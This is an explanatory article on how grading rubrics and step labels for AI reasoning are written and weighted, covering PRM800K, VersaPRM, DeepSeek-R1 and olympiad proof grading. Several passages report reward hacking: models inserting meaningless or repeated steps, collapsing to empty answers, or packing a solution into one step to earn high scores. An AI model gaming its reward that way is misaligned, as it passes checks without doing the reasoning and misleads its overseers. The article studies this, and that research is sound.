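# Who writes the grading rubrics for AI reasoning, and which standards of reasoning they encode

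## What a grading rubric for reasoning is

A grading rubric is a list of criteria for scoring a piece of work. Teachers have marked essays with rubrics for about half a century. More recently, AI developers have begun using them to score proofs, diagnoses and advice written by language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use the scores to test models and also as rewards in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model writes many answers and an algorithm adjusts it to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Whoever writes the criteria used in training therefore has some influence over how the model reasons, or at least how it presents its reasoning.

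### Criteria, weights and the score

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing what a model produces. A criterion is usually a yes-or-no question about the answer, such as whether it gives the correct dose of a drug. The rubric author (a person, an organisation or another model) writes the criteria and gives each one a weight, a number that sets how much it counts.

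Someone then has to read each answer and decide which criteria it meets. Training produces too many answers for people to do this. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 20,000 medical questions and sampled sixteen answers to each, or about 320,000 answers per pass through the questions. They used a second language model, known as a judge model, to assess the answers.

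Their formula for the score is the usual one. Add up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets, and divide by the total weight:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $k$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge model marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. If the weights are positive, the score $r$ runs from 0 to 1. The division puts a question with seven criteria on the same scale as one with twenty. The training algorithm uses $r$ as the reward without further human judgement.

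A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a matching final answer or a passed software test. It is the special case of a rubric reward with one criterion. With $k = 1$, $w_1 = 1$ and $c_1$ as the check, $r$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In practice, a program that compares two numbers returns the same verdict every time, whereas a judge model may not. *Autorubric* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing rubric rewards as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable. A check on the final answer also doesn't assess the method, so any route to the right number earns full marks.

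### Two answers under two weightings

Suppose the question is how a shop's final price compares with the original after the shop raises it by 20% and later cuts the new price by 20%. The short answer is "4% lower, since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96." The long answer starts from a price of 100, raises it to 120, subtracts 24 to get 96, and explains that the cut applies to a larger sum than the rise did. Both answers are correct. The rubric and both weightings are invented.

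| Criterion | Short answer | Long answer | Weighting A | Weighting B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the final price is 4% lower | yes | yes | 5 | 3 |
| Gives the price after each change | no | yes | 1 | 3 |
| Explains why the two percentages do not cancel | no | yes | 1 | 3 |
| Takes no more than two sentences | yes | no | 3 | 1 |
| **Score under A** | **0.8** | **0.7** | | |
| **Score under B** | **0.4** | **0.9** | | |

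Under weighting A, the short answer scores higher, with 8 points out of 10 against 7. Under weighting B, the long answer scores higher, with 9 against 4. The weight on correctness doesn't affect the order, because both answers are correct. Even if an author raised that weight to 50, the order would still depend on whether brevity outweighs the two criteria about explanation. So an author who puts most of the weight on correctness still uses the smaller weights to choose which style of reasoning scores higher when the model's answer is correct.

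Worse, under weighting B, the long answer would still beat the short correct answer if its last line wrongly said "6% lower". It would lose 3 points and score 0.6.

### What the author decides

Rubric writers choose what to list before they weight it, and anything they leave out has a weight of zero. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) gives the example of a rubric written from a single point of view for a broad question about the NASDAQ stock market. The rubric gave credit for completing the task on the surface, but did not cover whether the answer was feasible, whether its confidence was justified or whether anyone could verify its claims. Criteria can also apply to one question or to all questions. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat a developer's constitution (a set of general principles that applies to every question) and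 a rubric for a single question as the same kind of object at different levels of generality. Training seems to work less well with general criteria. Gunjal and colleagues found that one fixed list for every question, with items such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question. However, the fixed list also had equal weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of generality.

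How finely a rubric divides its criteria affects how much each consideration counts. Chen and colleagues distinguish holistic rubrics, which yield one overall judgement, analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, in which every criterion is a minimal yes-or-no proposition. The criterion about why the percentages do not cancel could be split into "says that the cut applies to a larger sum" and "concludes that the cut removes more money than the rise added". If each part has a weight of 1, as the undivided criterion had under weighting A, both answers score 8 out of 11. The short answer loses its lead, although the rubric contains no new consideration.

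Authors often simply choose the weights. Gunjal and colleagues set a number by hand for each label on their criteria: 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for "Pitfall", which marks common errors that the answer should avoid. They found that adding up fixed weights was controllable but sometimes brittle. They also tried giving the judge model the whole rubric, labels included, and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This gave the strongest results overall, but the trade-off between criteria then happens inside the judge model, where nobody can inspect it.

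Finally, the author decides whether the grader sees the reasoning trace, which is the text the model produces while working towards the answer, or only the final answer. Chen and colleagues' reason for grading the trace is that a model can reach a correct answer through flawed logic, which a grader who sees only the answer will miss. Process reward models, which developers train to score each step of a solution, are one way to grade the trace. But as Shan and Shao point out, grading the process assumes that the reasoning divides into steps in some meaningful way.

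### Explicitness, step granularity and caution

Criteria about the support for an answer encode epistemic norms, which are standards for how one ought to reason, support a claim or express doubt. These norms include how explicit the reasoning should be, how finely it should be divided into steps and how cautious it should be. People who reason well can disagree about each of them.

Explicitness is the norm that an answer must state its considerations and inferences to earn credit for them. (Chen and colleagues use the word to mean that the criteria themselves are in words.) The argument for it is that a grader can only check what is on the page, and an unstated reason may be bad or may not exist. But competent people leave out what their audience already knows in order to be understood. A lawyer who sees that a claim is past its deadline may say that and stop. A colleague who goes through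 nine other considerations has shown more reasoning, but may have made the decisive point harder to find. A second objection is that the considerations a person or model writes down need not be the ones that led to the conclusion, so rewarding written considerations may produce more writing without better thinking.

Step granularity is how large an inference can be and still count as one acceptable step. The short answer about the shop goes from two percentages to 0.96 in one multiplication. A grader who works with percentages every day would find that argument complete, and might well say it explains why the percentages don't cancel. A twelve-year-old may see only a trick. Small steps are easier to check individually, but there are more of them, and a reader can check them all and still miss the idea that connects them. The right step size depends on who is reading and what they can fill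 in for themselves, so it is hard to see what could settle it in general.

Caution is the norm of stating uncertainty, asking for missing information or declining to answer. Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord may keep the deposit, but doesn't mention a country. One adviser will first ask where the flat is. Another will give the rule that holds in most places and flag the exceptions. The two may know the same law and be equally sure of it, but they disagree about whether it is worse for the tenant to act on a wrong answer or to leave without one. More legal knowledge would not resolve that disagreement.

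### The 1961 study of essay marking

Education researchers have long documented this kind of disagreement among competent graders. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) set out to measure it in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, a study at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation. They had 53 readers use a nine-point scale to grade 300 papers by first-year college students. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives, and they had no common scoring guide.

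Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven of the nine possible grades. The median correlation between two readers' grades was .31, where 1 means the grades rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they have no relation.

The researchers then applied factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of variables that move together. The variables here were the readers. Beneath the scatter there was a core of agreement about general merit, and beyond that core the readers fell into five "schools of thought". The researchers used the readers' comments, which they had sorted into 55 categories, to describe what each school cared about:

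- ideas, including relevance, clarity, development and persuasiveness
- form, mainly organisation and analysis
- flavour, meaning style, interest and sincerity
- mechanics, such as punctuation and grammar
- wording, the choice and arrangement of words

The schools account for most of the systematic variability in grades, but more than half of the total variability was random or peculiar to individual readers. An earlier ETS study, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (Torgerson and Green, 1950), used 20 readers and 38 essays and found three weak groups that could have been due to chance. Later accounts are also imprecise. *An assessment beach read* (Suskie, 2015) describes a factor analysis of comments on thousands of papers, while the abstract of the 1961 report describes 300 papers and an analysis of correlations between grades.

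Vanguri reports in *What Scoring Rubrics Teach Students (and Teachers) about Style* that the schools of readers mostly did not follow occupation. The exception was flavour, where the three readers who fitted the school best were all writers or editors. If that holds outside essay marking, a developer who recruits rubric authors by profession does not select a standard by doing so, and the authors may hold several.

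The five categories soon became a marking scale. By 1974, in Suskie's account, Diederich had a rating slip with eight criteria, each on a five-point scale: ideas, organisation, wording, flavour, usage, punctuation, spelling and handwriting. Ideas and organisation counted double, so together they made up 40% of the mark, while handwriting counted as much as flavour. Haswell (2014) writes in *Paul B. Diederich?* that researchers used versions of this "Diederich scale" for more than two decades, and traces a line from it to later scales for second-language writing. Suskie also mentions the 6+1 Trait rubrics, which teachers developed in the 1980s and which became common in American schools.

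Scholars of writing dispute whether this was progress. In *To Tell the Truth*, Broad (2003) quotes the 1961 report's statement that competent readers "genuinely differ in tastes and standards", and complains that the researchers then treated the difference as error and built a tool to remove it. He does grant that rubrics helped essays to displace multiple-choice grammar tests and made marking less capricious. Haswell defends Diederich, who meant the scale as a common vocabulary in which teachers could work out their differences. Haswell may well be right about Diederich's intentions, but this doesn't answer the complaint about later use. ASCD's *The View from Somewhere* cites a 2005 Michigan state rubric that was presented to pupils as an account of what readers think about when they score. Such a rubric also prescribes what readers think about. Agreement among graders who share a rubric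 is evidence that they can apply the same standard, but weak evidence at best that each would have chosen it. The same caution applies to a judge model that matches human graders.

### Who writes rubrics now

Chen and colleagues sort today's rubrics by how much of the work people do. For some rubrics, physicians, lawyers and finance professionals write every criterion, which is expensive. For others, a language model generates the criteria from the user's instructions, a reference answer, the contrast between good and bad responses, or existing documents such as court judgments. In between, a model may draft the criteria and experts correct them, and then judge models apply the result at scale. AI labs also write criteria, most visibly the general principles in their constitutions.

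A single rubric often has several authors. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, the reference answers came from existing datasets. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini turned those answers into 7 to 20 criteria per question and labelled each criterion by importance. The researchers wrote the principles for good criteria and chose the numerical weight of each label. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether an answer met the criteria.

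## OpenAI's step labels for mathematics

To train a process reward model, developers need steps that someone has judged good or bad. OpenAI produced the best-known collection of these judgments. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, hired people to read solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems for secondary-school students. The readers labelled the steps positive, neutral or negative, and the definitions of these labels work as a short rubric for each step. OpenAI released the result as PRM800K, which holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

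### The three labels

A step is neutral if it is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that a reader can easily verify. It is positive if it meets all of those conditions and also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative. A step can therefore be true and still be negative, because checking it takes too much work. (Elsewhere in the paper, Lightman and colleagues describe neutral as a label for ambiguous cases, including steps that are subtly misleading. It is hard to see how a misleading step could also be reasonable, so the two accounts don't quite fit together.)

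OpenAI also published its full instructions to labellers, with the labels renamed Great, Okay and Bad. In them, "easily" means within about 30 seconds, or somewhat longer for a labeller who is rusty in that area of mathematics. Labellers could use a calculator for simple arithmetic and look up a theorem with a quick web search. If they felt they needed pencil and paper, the step was Bad, on the grounds that the model hadn't explained it well enough. A step that relied on a more obscure theorem was also Bad.

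A Great step had to be something a smart person might try. It could lead in the wrong direction, as long as this wasn't immediately obvious, because OpenAI wanted models to learn to recover from failed attempts. A step that restated the problem or stalled was rated Okay. To find the last digit of $2^{10000}$, for example, a model might list the last digits of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The first few lines are Great because they help reveal a pattern, but the rating drops to Okay somewhere between $2^6$ and $2^{10}$, at the labeller's discretion.

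The instructions also require reasoning to be explicit. Suppose a model has to show that every solution of $x^2 + x = 0$ is an integer. It divides by $x$ "if $x$ is not 0", gets $x = -1$, and concludes that the proof is complete. The conclusion is true, but the last line is labeled Bad because the model never dealt with $x = 0$. Adding a sentence stating that 0 is also an integer would make the whole solution good.

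### Who applied the standard, and to what

OpenAI's researchers wrote the definitions. In the acknowledgements, they thank a team at Scale, a data-labelling company, and "the many data-labelers", but don't describe the labellers' mathematical background. OpenAI did measure how often the labellers agreed with its researchers. Before the main phase, each candidate labelled 30 test questions, and OpenAI accepted only those who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. It kept mixing test questions into the work, removed labellers whose agreement fell too far, and wrote teaching material about common mistakes. As with the essay graders, this agreement is little evidence that the labellers would have chosen the standard themselves.

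The researchers trained the language model to write its solutions line by line and counted each line as one step, so the model's line breaks determined where steps began and ended. A line could hold a single substitution or half a page of algebra compressed into one equation. The rule about easy checking was the main limit on step size. Under that rule, an oversized step was labeled negative, while a needlessly small one was neutral at worst.

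Lightman and colleagues showed labellers the correct final answer to help them notice their own misunderstandings, but withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing them towards one method. This seems a sensible compromise, and it left room for unusual methods. However, a labeller who sees that a solution ends in the wrong number knows that it contains an error, and may blame a line that is odd but valid.

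### A correct leap

The problem in this example is to find the sum of the fifth powers of two numbers that add up to 5 and multiply to 3. The solution below is invented, and its labels follow OpenAI's rules.

| Line | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Call the numbers $a$ and $b$, so $a + b = 5$ and $ab = 3$. | positive | Correct, and sets up the problem |
| We want to find $a^5 + b^5$. | neutral | Correct, but only restates the question |
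| Therefore $a^5 + b^5 = 1475$. | negative | Correct, but most people need pencil and paper to check it |
| Answer: 1475 | none | Labelling stops at the first negative step |

The missing work is short. The squares add up to $5^2 - 2 \times 3 = 19$. Each later sum of powers is 5 times the previous sum minus 3 times the one before it, because $a + b = 5$ and $ab = 3$. The cubes add up to $5 \times 19 - 3 \times 5 = 80$, the fourth powers to $5 \times 80 - 3 \times 19 = 343$, and the fifth powers to $5 \times 343 - 3 \times 80 = 1475$. If the model states the rule and gives each sum its own line, a labeller can check every line in seconds and label it positive.

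Someone who trains for mathematical olympiads may know this rule and confirm 1475 in her head within half a minute, so the label depends partly on who the labeller is. Graders of whole proofs have the same problem. The negative label also doesn't distinguish false steps from true but under-explained ones. OpenAI's rule still has a reasonable defence, because when a language model writes 1475 with no working, the number may be a guess, and a labeller who can't check it can't tell. A grader with no reason to trust the writer might well treat the two faults alike.

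### Why labelling stopped at the first error

In phase 1, which supplied about 5% of the labels, the model proposed several next lines at each point and people labelled all of them. If every proposal was negative, a labeller could write a line instead. Otherwise the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive line, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral lines that sounded reasonable but made almost no progress. The procedure had no way to end such a run because it allowed solutions to continue from neutral lines.

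For phase 2, the model wrote complete solutions in advance, and labellers stopped at the first negative step. This saved labour and simplified the comparison with outcome supervision, in which a reward model is trained only on whether whole solutions are right or wrong. For a wrong solution, the step labels now added only the location of the first mistake.

The cut-off added the norm that nothing after a mistake earns credit. Under the instructions, a Great step could point out an earlier error, but in phase 2 the labelling would normally have ended before reaching such a step.

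OpenAI also chose which solutions labellers saw. Over ten rounds, the researchers retrained their reward model and sent labellers wrong-answer solutions that the model rated highly. In phase 2, 13.2% of the solutions ended correctly, compared with 85.1% in phase 1. In a smaller experiment, choosing convincing wrong solutions made the labels about 2.6 times as data-efficient. This selection also meant that labellers rarely saw correct but abrupt solutions like the one above, so the labels are probably much better evidence about false steps than about large ones.

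### What the labels achieved

After each line, the trained reward model estimates the probability that the step is correct, counting neutral steps as correct. It multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A ten-line solution with 0.98 for each line scores 0.82, and a twenty-line one scores 0.67. Multiplying therefore slightly disadvantages solutions with more steps, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledge, even though the labels favour small steps.

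In the main test, GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems kept out of training, and the reward model trained on step labels picked one solution per problem. Its picks had the correct final answer 78.2% of the time. This beat both a majority vote among the solutions and an outcome-supervised reward model, by a margin that grew with the number of solutions. On 234 newer exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, with 100 solutions each, the step-label model got 72.9% right, the outcome-supervised model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

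The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using the large reward model in place of human labellers. Training on step labels again gave better results. Uesato and colleagues had found in 2022 that the two methods gave similar accuracy on primary-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute the similar accuracy to the smaller number of step labels in the earlier work, and their own results with little data fit that explanation.

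None of this shows that a 30-second step is the right size. OpenAI measured success by the final answer, and the paper reports no separate test of the checking rule. The rule about progress mattered very little, since counting neutral steps as negative lowered the main result from 78.2% to 77.4%. OpenAI used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions and didn't train the solution-writing model on its scores, so the experiment provides no evidence about transmission. The researchers expected such training to make reasoning easier to interpret, because it would encourage models to "follow a process endorsed by humans".

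### The same rules in law and philosophy

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended OpenAI's definitions beyond mathematics, using them to label reasoning in 14 subjects, including law, history and philosophy. One language model answered college-level multiple-choice questions, and a larger one looked for the first bad step in each answer. The labelling prompt defines GOOD, OK and BAD steps in terms close to OpenAI's. A step is BAD if it contradicts the correct answer, which the prompt supplies, or if checking it requires extensive effort, such as detailed calculations or obscure references.

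The researchers checked 90 of these labelled solutions by hand. They agreed with 83% of the verdicts that a solution had no bad step and 70% of the verdicts that it had one. When they removed both the definitions and the correct answer from the prompt, agreement with the "no bad step" verdicts fell to 7%. The labels depend on what people put into the prompt, but because the researchers removed both items at once, the test cannot show how much the definitions contributed.

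Reward models trained only on mathematics helped little in other fields. Zeng and colleagues used each reward model to weight the votes among 16 answers to a question. In law, the mathematics models changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.3 percentage points compared with an unweighted vote, while VersaPRM raised it by 7.9 points, from 35.9% to 43.9%. In philosophy, VersaPRM raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and no mathematics model raised it by more than half a point.

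The definitions can help to pick the right option on a law exam. It is much less clear whether they suit legal argument, partly because the decisive step in a dispute may rest on a little-known judgment that takes an hour to find and read. A labeller following the prompt would mark that step BAD, even though finding such judgments is part of a lawyer's skill.

The other problem is that legal arguments are often structured differently from mathematical derivations. In a derivation, each step usually depends on earlier ones, so one false step invalidates the result. Lawyers often argue in the alternative: the lease had already ended, and even if it hadn't, the landlord broke its terms. If the first claim fails, the second may still win the case. VersaPRM's labels stop at the first BAD step, and Zeng and colleagues score a solution by its weakest step, so a poor first argument would keep a good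 second one from getting full credit.

Correctness is also hard to judge in philosophy. Under the prompt, a GOOD step must be accurate and fit known principles. But competent philosophers disagree about whether people can be responsible for things they could not have avoided, so a labeller who marks that premise either way has taken a side. Multiple-choice exams supply an official answer, which hides this problem. Zeng and colleagues suggest harder, open-ended questions as a better test.

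Potato, a labelling tool, has since built in part of this standard. Its manual page, *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, cites PRM800K as a basis for labelling the actions of AI agents. In the default mode, a person clicks on the first incorrect step and the program marks every earlier step as correct. The labels therefore look much the same whether or not an agent recovers from a wrong turn.

### DeepSeek's alternative

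The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models for its reasoning model R1 and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that it is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning, and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels are too expensive to scale. The paper also reports that models learn to exploit a learned reward, getting high scores without reasoning well. According to *SophiaVL-R1* (2025), a model may exploit step scores by, for example, repeating valid steps or inserting meaningless ones.

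*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists a clear definition of a step among the requirements for building a process reward model. OpenAI treated each line as a step, which works tolerably for school algebra. It works less well for a long reasoning trace full of false starts and changes of plan, because many of the lines make no claim that could be right or wrong.

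DeepSeek trained an initial version, R1-Zero, by rewarding only correct final answers and the required output format. The researchers left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human-defined patterns would limit what the model could discover. OpenAI had hoped for nearly the opposite in 2023. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common in its output. PRM800K's conventions fit this behaviour poorly, because a solution that corrects an error still contains an incorrect step. Final-answer rewards have since become a standard part of training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the newest type of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial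 training on text.

DeepSeek did not leave the trace entirely alone, however. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1, the researchers added a reward for language consistency:

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words in the trace}}$$

A trace of 1,000 words with 50 in another language gets a reward of 0.95. DeepSeek adds this to the other rewards, so a trace written in one language gets the full language reward even if its argument makes no sense. The researchers tested the reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without it, language mixing grew worse as training went on. The reward kept consistency stable and left mathematical performance about the same, but coding performance fell slightly. They accepted the loss because people prefer traces they can read.

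This is in effect a one-item rubric for the trace, written by the lab. It is also a fairly clear case of a rubric's standard passing into a model, because the comparison isolates the reward and the trained behaviour follows it. DeepSeek's reward for helpfulness covered only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, while its reward for harmlessness also covered the trace.

### Step scores without human labels

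Other researchers kept step scores but stopped using human labellers. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a common method in which a model completes a partial solution several times. If three of five completions reach the correct answer, the partial solution scores 0.6. A step counts as good if the model is likely to reach the correct answer from it, regardless of how easily a person can check the step. The leap to 1475 would score close to 1, since nearly every completion would just copy the number into the answer.

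Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, do without correct answers as well. They give a general-purpose language model a solution with a plus sign after each step up to some point and a minus sign after the next one. They then read off the probabilities that the model assigns to those signs. The score for a first error at step $j$ is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+}$$

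where $p_t^{+}$ and $p_t^{-}$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$. Suppose the model assigns a plus to three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7. An error at step 1 then has probability 0.1, a first error at step 2 has 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, a first error at step 3 has 0.108, and a solution with no error has 0.252. Step 2 is the best guess. The researchers score about 13 solutions together, which makes the judgements more reliable, and train a process reward model to favour the high-scoring positions.

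People still set part of the standard here. The researchers wrote the prompt, under which a step fails if it is mathematically incorrect or logically flawed, and they kept the convention of looking for the first error, though the 30-second rule no longer applies. The language model's training determines what counts as a flaw.

The change of standard made almost no difference to how accurately the reward models chose answers. When the unsupervised reward model picked one of eight solutions to each problem, its accuracy averaged 60.1% over three mathematical benchmarks. A matching reward model trained with PRM800K's labels reached 60.0%, and Math-Shepherd, an earlier reward model whose labels come from sampled completions, reached 60.4%. These models use different standards for a good step, so final-answer accuracy seems to be a poor way to decide between them.

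The differences appeared when Gadetsky and colleagues used the reward models for training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the reward model built on PRM800K's labels collapsed after about 30 rounds, giving empty or nearly empty answers that scored well. With the unsupervised reward model, the collapse came after about 100 rounds and was milder, with the trained model writing one correct opening step and then stopping.

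To find the cause, the researchers trained a third reward model by the ordinary supervised method, but on labels from the unsupervised one. This time the model in training packed its entire solution into a single long step. The researchers conclude that how a model games the reward depends more on the pattern of the labels than on the training method. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a single comparison with one model, but it suggests that step labels can shape a trained model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. OpenAI's labellers would probably have marked such a step negative because it is too hard to check, whereas a prompt that covers only correctness gives no reason to object to it.

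## Grading mathematical proofs

Suppose a competition asks for every strictly increasing function $g$ that takes every real value and satisfies $g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x$. A model tries $g(x) = ax + b$. Substituting gives $a^2 = a + 20$ and $ab = 0$, so $a$ is 5 or −4 and $b$ is 0, and only $g(x) = 5x$ is increasing. The model states that this is the only solution, which is true, but it hasn't ruled out functions that aren't straight lines. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found this argument in the output of OpenAI's model o3. They write in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* that it would earn little or nothing at an olympiad, although a check on the final answer would give it full marks.

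AI models can find many more correct answers than valid proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) had people read the arguments behind correct final answers. Requiring a valid proof lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 8% and that of o3 by almost 30%, although the two had found similar numbers of correct answers.

### The seven-point scale

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students, marks each problem from 0 to 7. Evan Chen, who writes guidance for olympiad graders, blogs as vEnhance. There, vEnhance (2024), in *Against exploitable rubrics*, lists what the marks traditionally meant:

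| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 7 | Problem solved |
| 6 | Tiny slip that the contestant could repair |
| 5 | Small gap or mistake away from the centre of the argument |
| 2 | Lots of genuine progress |
| 1 | Significant, non-trivial progress |
| 0 | Busy work or special cases |

Graders first decide whether the student has essentially solved the problem, then give a mark of 5–7 if so or 0–2 if not. Marks of 3 and 4 are rare.

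Many olympiad rubrics don't simply add up points for each part of a proof. *Guidance for problem captains* (Chen, 2025) describes schemes that graders call "2 + 2 = 7", in which either half of a problem alone earns 2 points and both together earn 7. Under the weighted sum that most AI rubrics use, two equal halves would earn 3.5 each. Chen wants a student's total to track the number of problems solved, so that a contestant with one full solution doesn't lose to someone with fragments of several. He accepts that low scores may discourage students. The same choice between scoring methods arises in training AI models, since an additive rubric lets a model earn points for fragments without ever finishing a proof.

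### Who writes the mark schemes

At the IMO, coordinators from the host country draft the marking schemes and a jury of national team leaders approves them. Chen's guidance is for a smaller American contest, the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), where each problem has a "problem captain" who writes its rubric. The captain solves the problem, lists milestones and likely errors, and tries the draft on some student papers. Chen recommends asking the other graders how many points to assign, because the right number depends on how generous the other rubrics are. The captain also rules on solutions that the rubric doesn't cover.

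Grading strictness varies "dramatically" between competitions and countries, and Chen calls it partly a matter of national culture. American contests have traditionally given little partial credit, while the IMO gives more. Equally expert graders can therefore give the same unfinished proof different marks.

Researchers who grade models' proofs often have to write the grading scheme themselves. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) doesn't publish its schemes, so the evaluators for *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) wrote their own, drawing on solutions from an online forum. A model's reported USAMO score may therefore rest on a scheme that USAMO graders never used. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues had a language model draft schemes for 145 problems and experts check them. They wanted written schemes because partial credit is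 highly subjective without them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, includes a prompt that tells a model to write the scheme from the official solution and to treat that solution as fully correct.

### What a proof may leave out

A 2021 USEMO problem shows how much a proof's score can depend on the marking scheme. The problem is to find every $n$ such that $2^n - 1$ has exactly $n$ divisors. One solution uses the fact that $2^r - 1$ is a perfect square only when $r = 1$. The proof takes one line, because for $r \ge 2$ the number leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, and no square does. A student who states the fact without proof loses a point, but one who cites Mihăilescu's theorem, which says that 8 and 9 are the only consecutive perfect powers, loses nothing, even though that theorem was an open conjecture for more than a century.

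Rubrics for models differ on whether a solution may cite a known result without proving it. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), on training Nvidia's Nemotron models, allows established theorems with a recognised name. *MathArena* (2025) allowed models competing on the 2025 IMO problems to use a result famous enough for a Wikipedia page, but set a score of zero for using research results beyond early university courses. DeepSeek's rule, printed in full in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), is the strictest, requiring a solution to prove anything it cites from a paper.

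| Rubric | An otherwise perfect solution that cites Mihăilescu's theorem |
|---|---|
| USEMO 2021 | Full marks |
| Nemotron judge prompt | Full marks, if the solution checks the theorem's conditions |
| MathArena instructions | Allowed by the Wikipedia test, zero by the coursework test |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | At most half marks, if the judge reads the rule literally |

The rubrics also differ on presentation. Under MathArena's instructions, human judges grade clarity, and if a step isn't properly explained, "the judge will assume that you cannot explain it". OpenAI's step labellers worked on much the same assumption. Under the Nemotron prompt, style and verbosity don't affect the score. *RefGrader* (2025), an automated grading system, takes the less usual approach of deducting more points for a missing step if it would have been hard to find. OpenAI's test was how hard a step was to check.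 The two tests give different results for a clever substitution, which may take an hour to find and ten seconds to verify.

### How often graders agree

Luong and colleagues' IMO-ProofBench, from Google DeepMind, has 60 problems and reduces the scale to four main ratings: correct (7), almost correct (6), partial progress (1) and incorrect (0), though human experts may give any whole number in between. Luong and colleagues acknowledge that grading is partly subjective, for example in deciding whether a claim is justified well enough, and argue that a finer scale makes these judgements matter less.

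The Open Proof Corpus goes the other way and uses only "correct" and "incorrect". Its 13 judges, all former IMO contestants or finalists in national selection, graded 5,062 proofs by six models. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Dekoninck and colleagues infer an individual error rate $p$ from

$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.05$. This assumes that each proof has one right verdict and that judges sometimes miss it. If two judges hold different standards, neither has made an error and the formula doesn't apply.

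Agreement is much lower on the finer scale. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to USAMO problems and had two experts mark each from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time. The researchers also report quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

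| Graders | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans (Dekoninck and colleagues) | correct or incorrect | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 and human labels (Dekoninck and colleagues) | correct or incorrect | 89.3%, or 90.8% by majority of five runs |
| Two experts (Ospanov and colleagues) | 0–7 | 58% identical, 85% within one point, kappa 0.76 |
| Models and experts, with mark scheme and reference solution (Ospanov and colleagues) | 0–7 | kappa below 0.70 |
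| Models and experts, without either (Ospanov and colleagues) | 0–7 | kappa at most 0.53 |

Judge models look better when researchers compare average scores. Google DeepMind's automatic grader receives a reference solution and guidelines for each problem. Its average scores for 14 models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on the easier half of IMO-ProofBench and 0.93 on the harder half. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) also reports high consistency between this kind of grading and blind expert scores. But averaging over 30 problems hides mistakes on single proofs. When Luong and colleagues gave models only the problem and a proof, the best model chose the correct one of four categories 54% of the time. A developer can use a grader like that to rank models, but in reinforcement learning its errors on individual proofs become errors in the reward.

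Some of those errors favour familiar methods. In one case, a model solved a geometry problem using a method the guidelines didn't cover, but left a condition out of its main lemma. The human grader gave the solution 6 because the fix was obvious. The automatic grader marked the whole solution wrong because the lemma was false as stated.

### How DeepSeek turned a proof rubric into a reward

DeepSeekMath-V2 is a clear example of a proof rubric in training. DeepSeek's researchers wrote a rubric with three scores:

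- 1 if the solution is completely correct, with every step carried out properly and clearly demonstrated
- 0.5 if it is generally correct but omits some details or contains minor errors
- 0 if it has fatal errors or severe omissions, or doesn't address the problem
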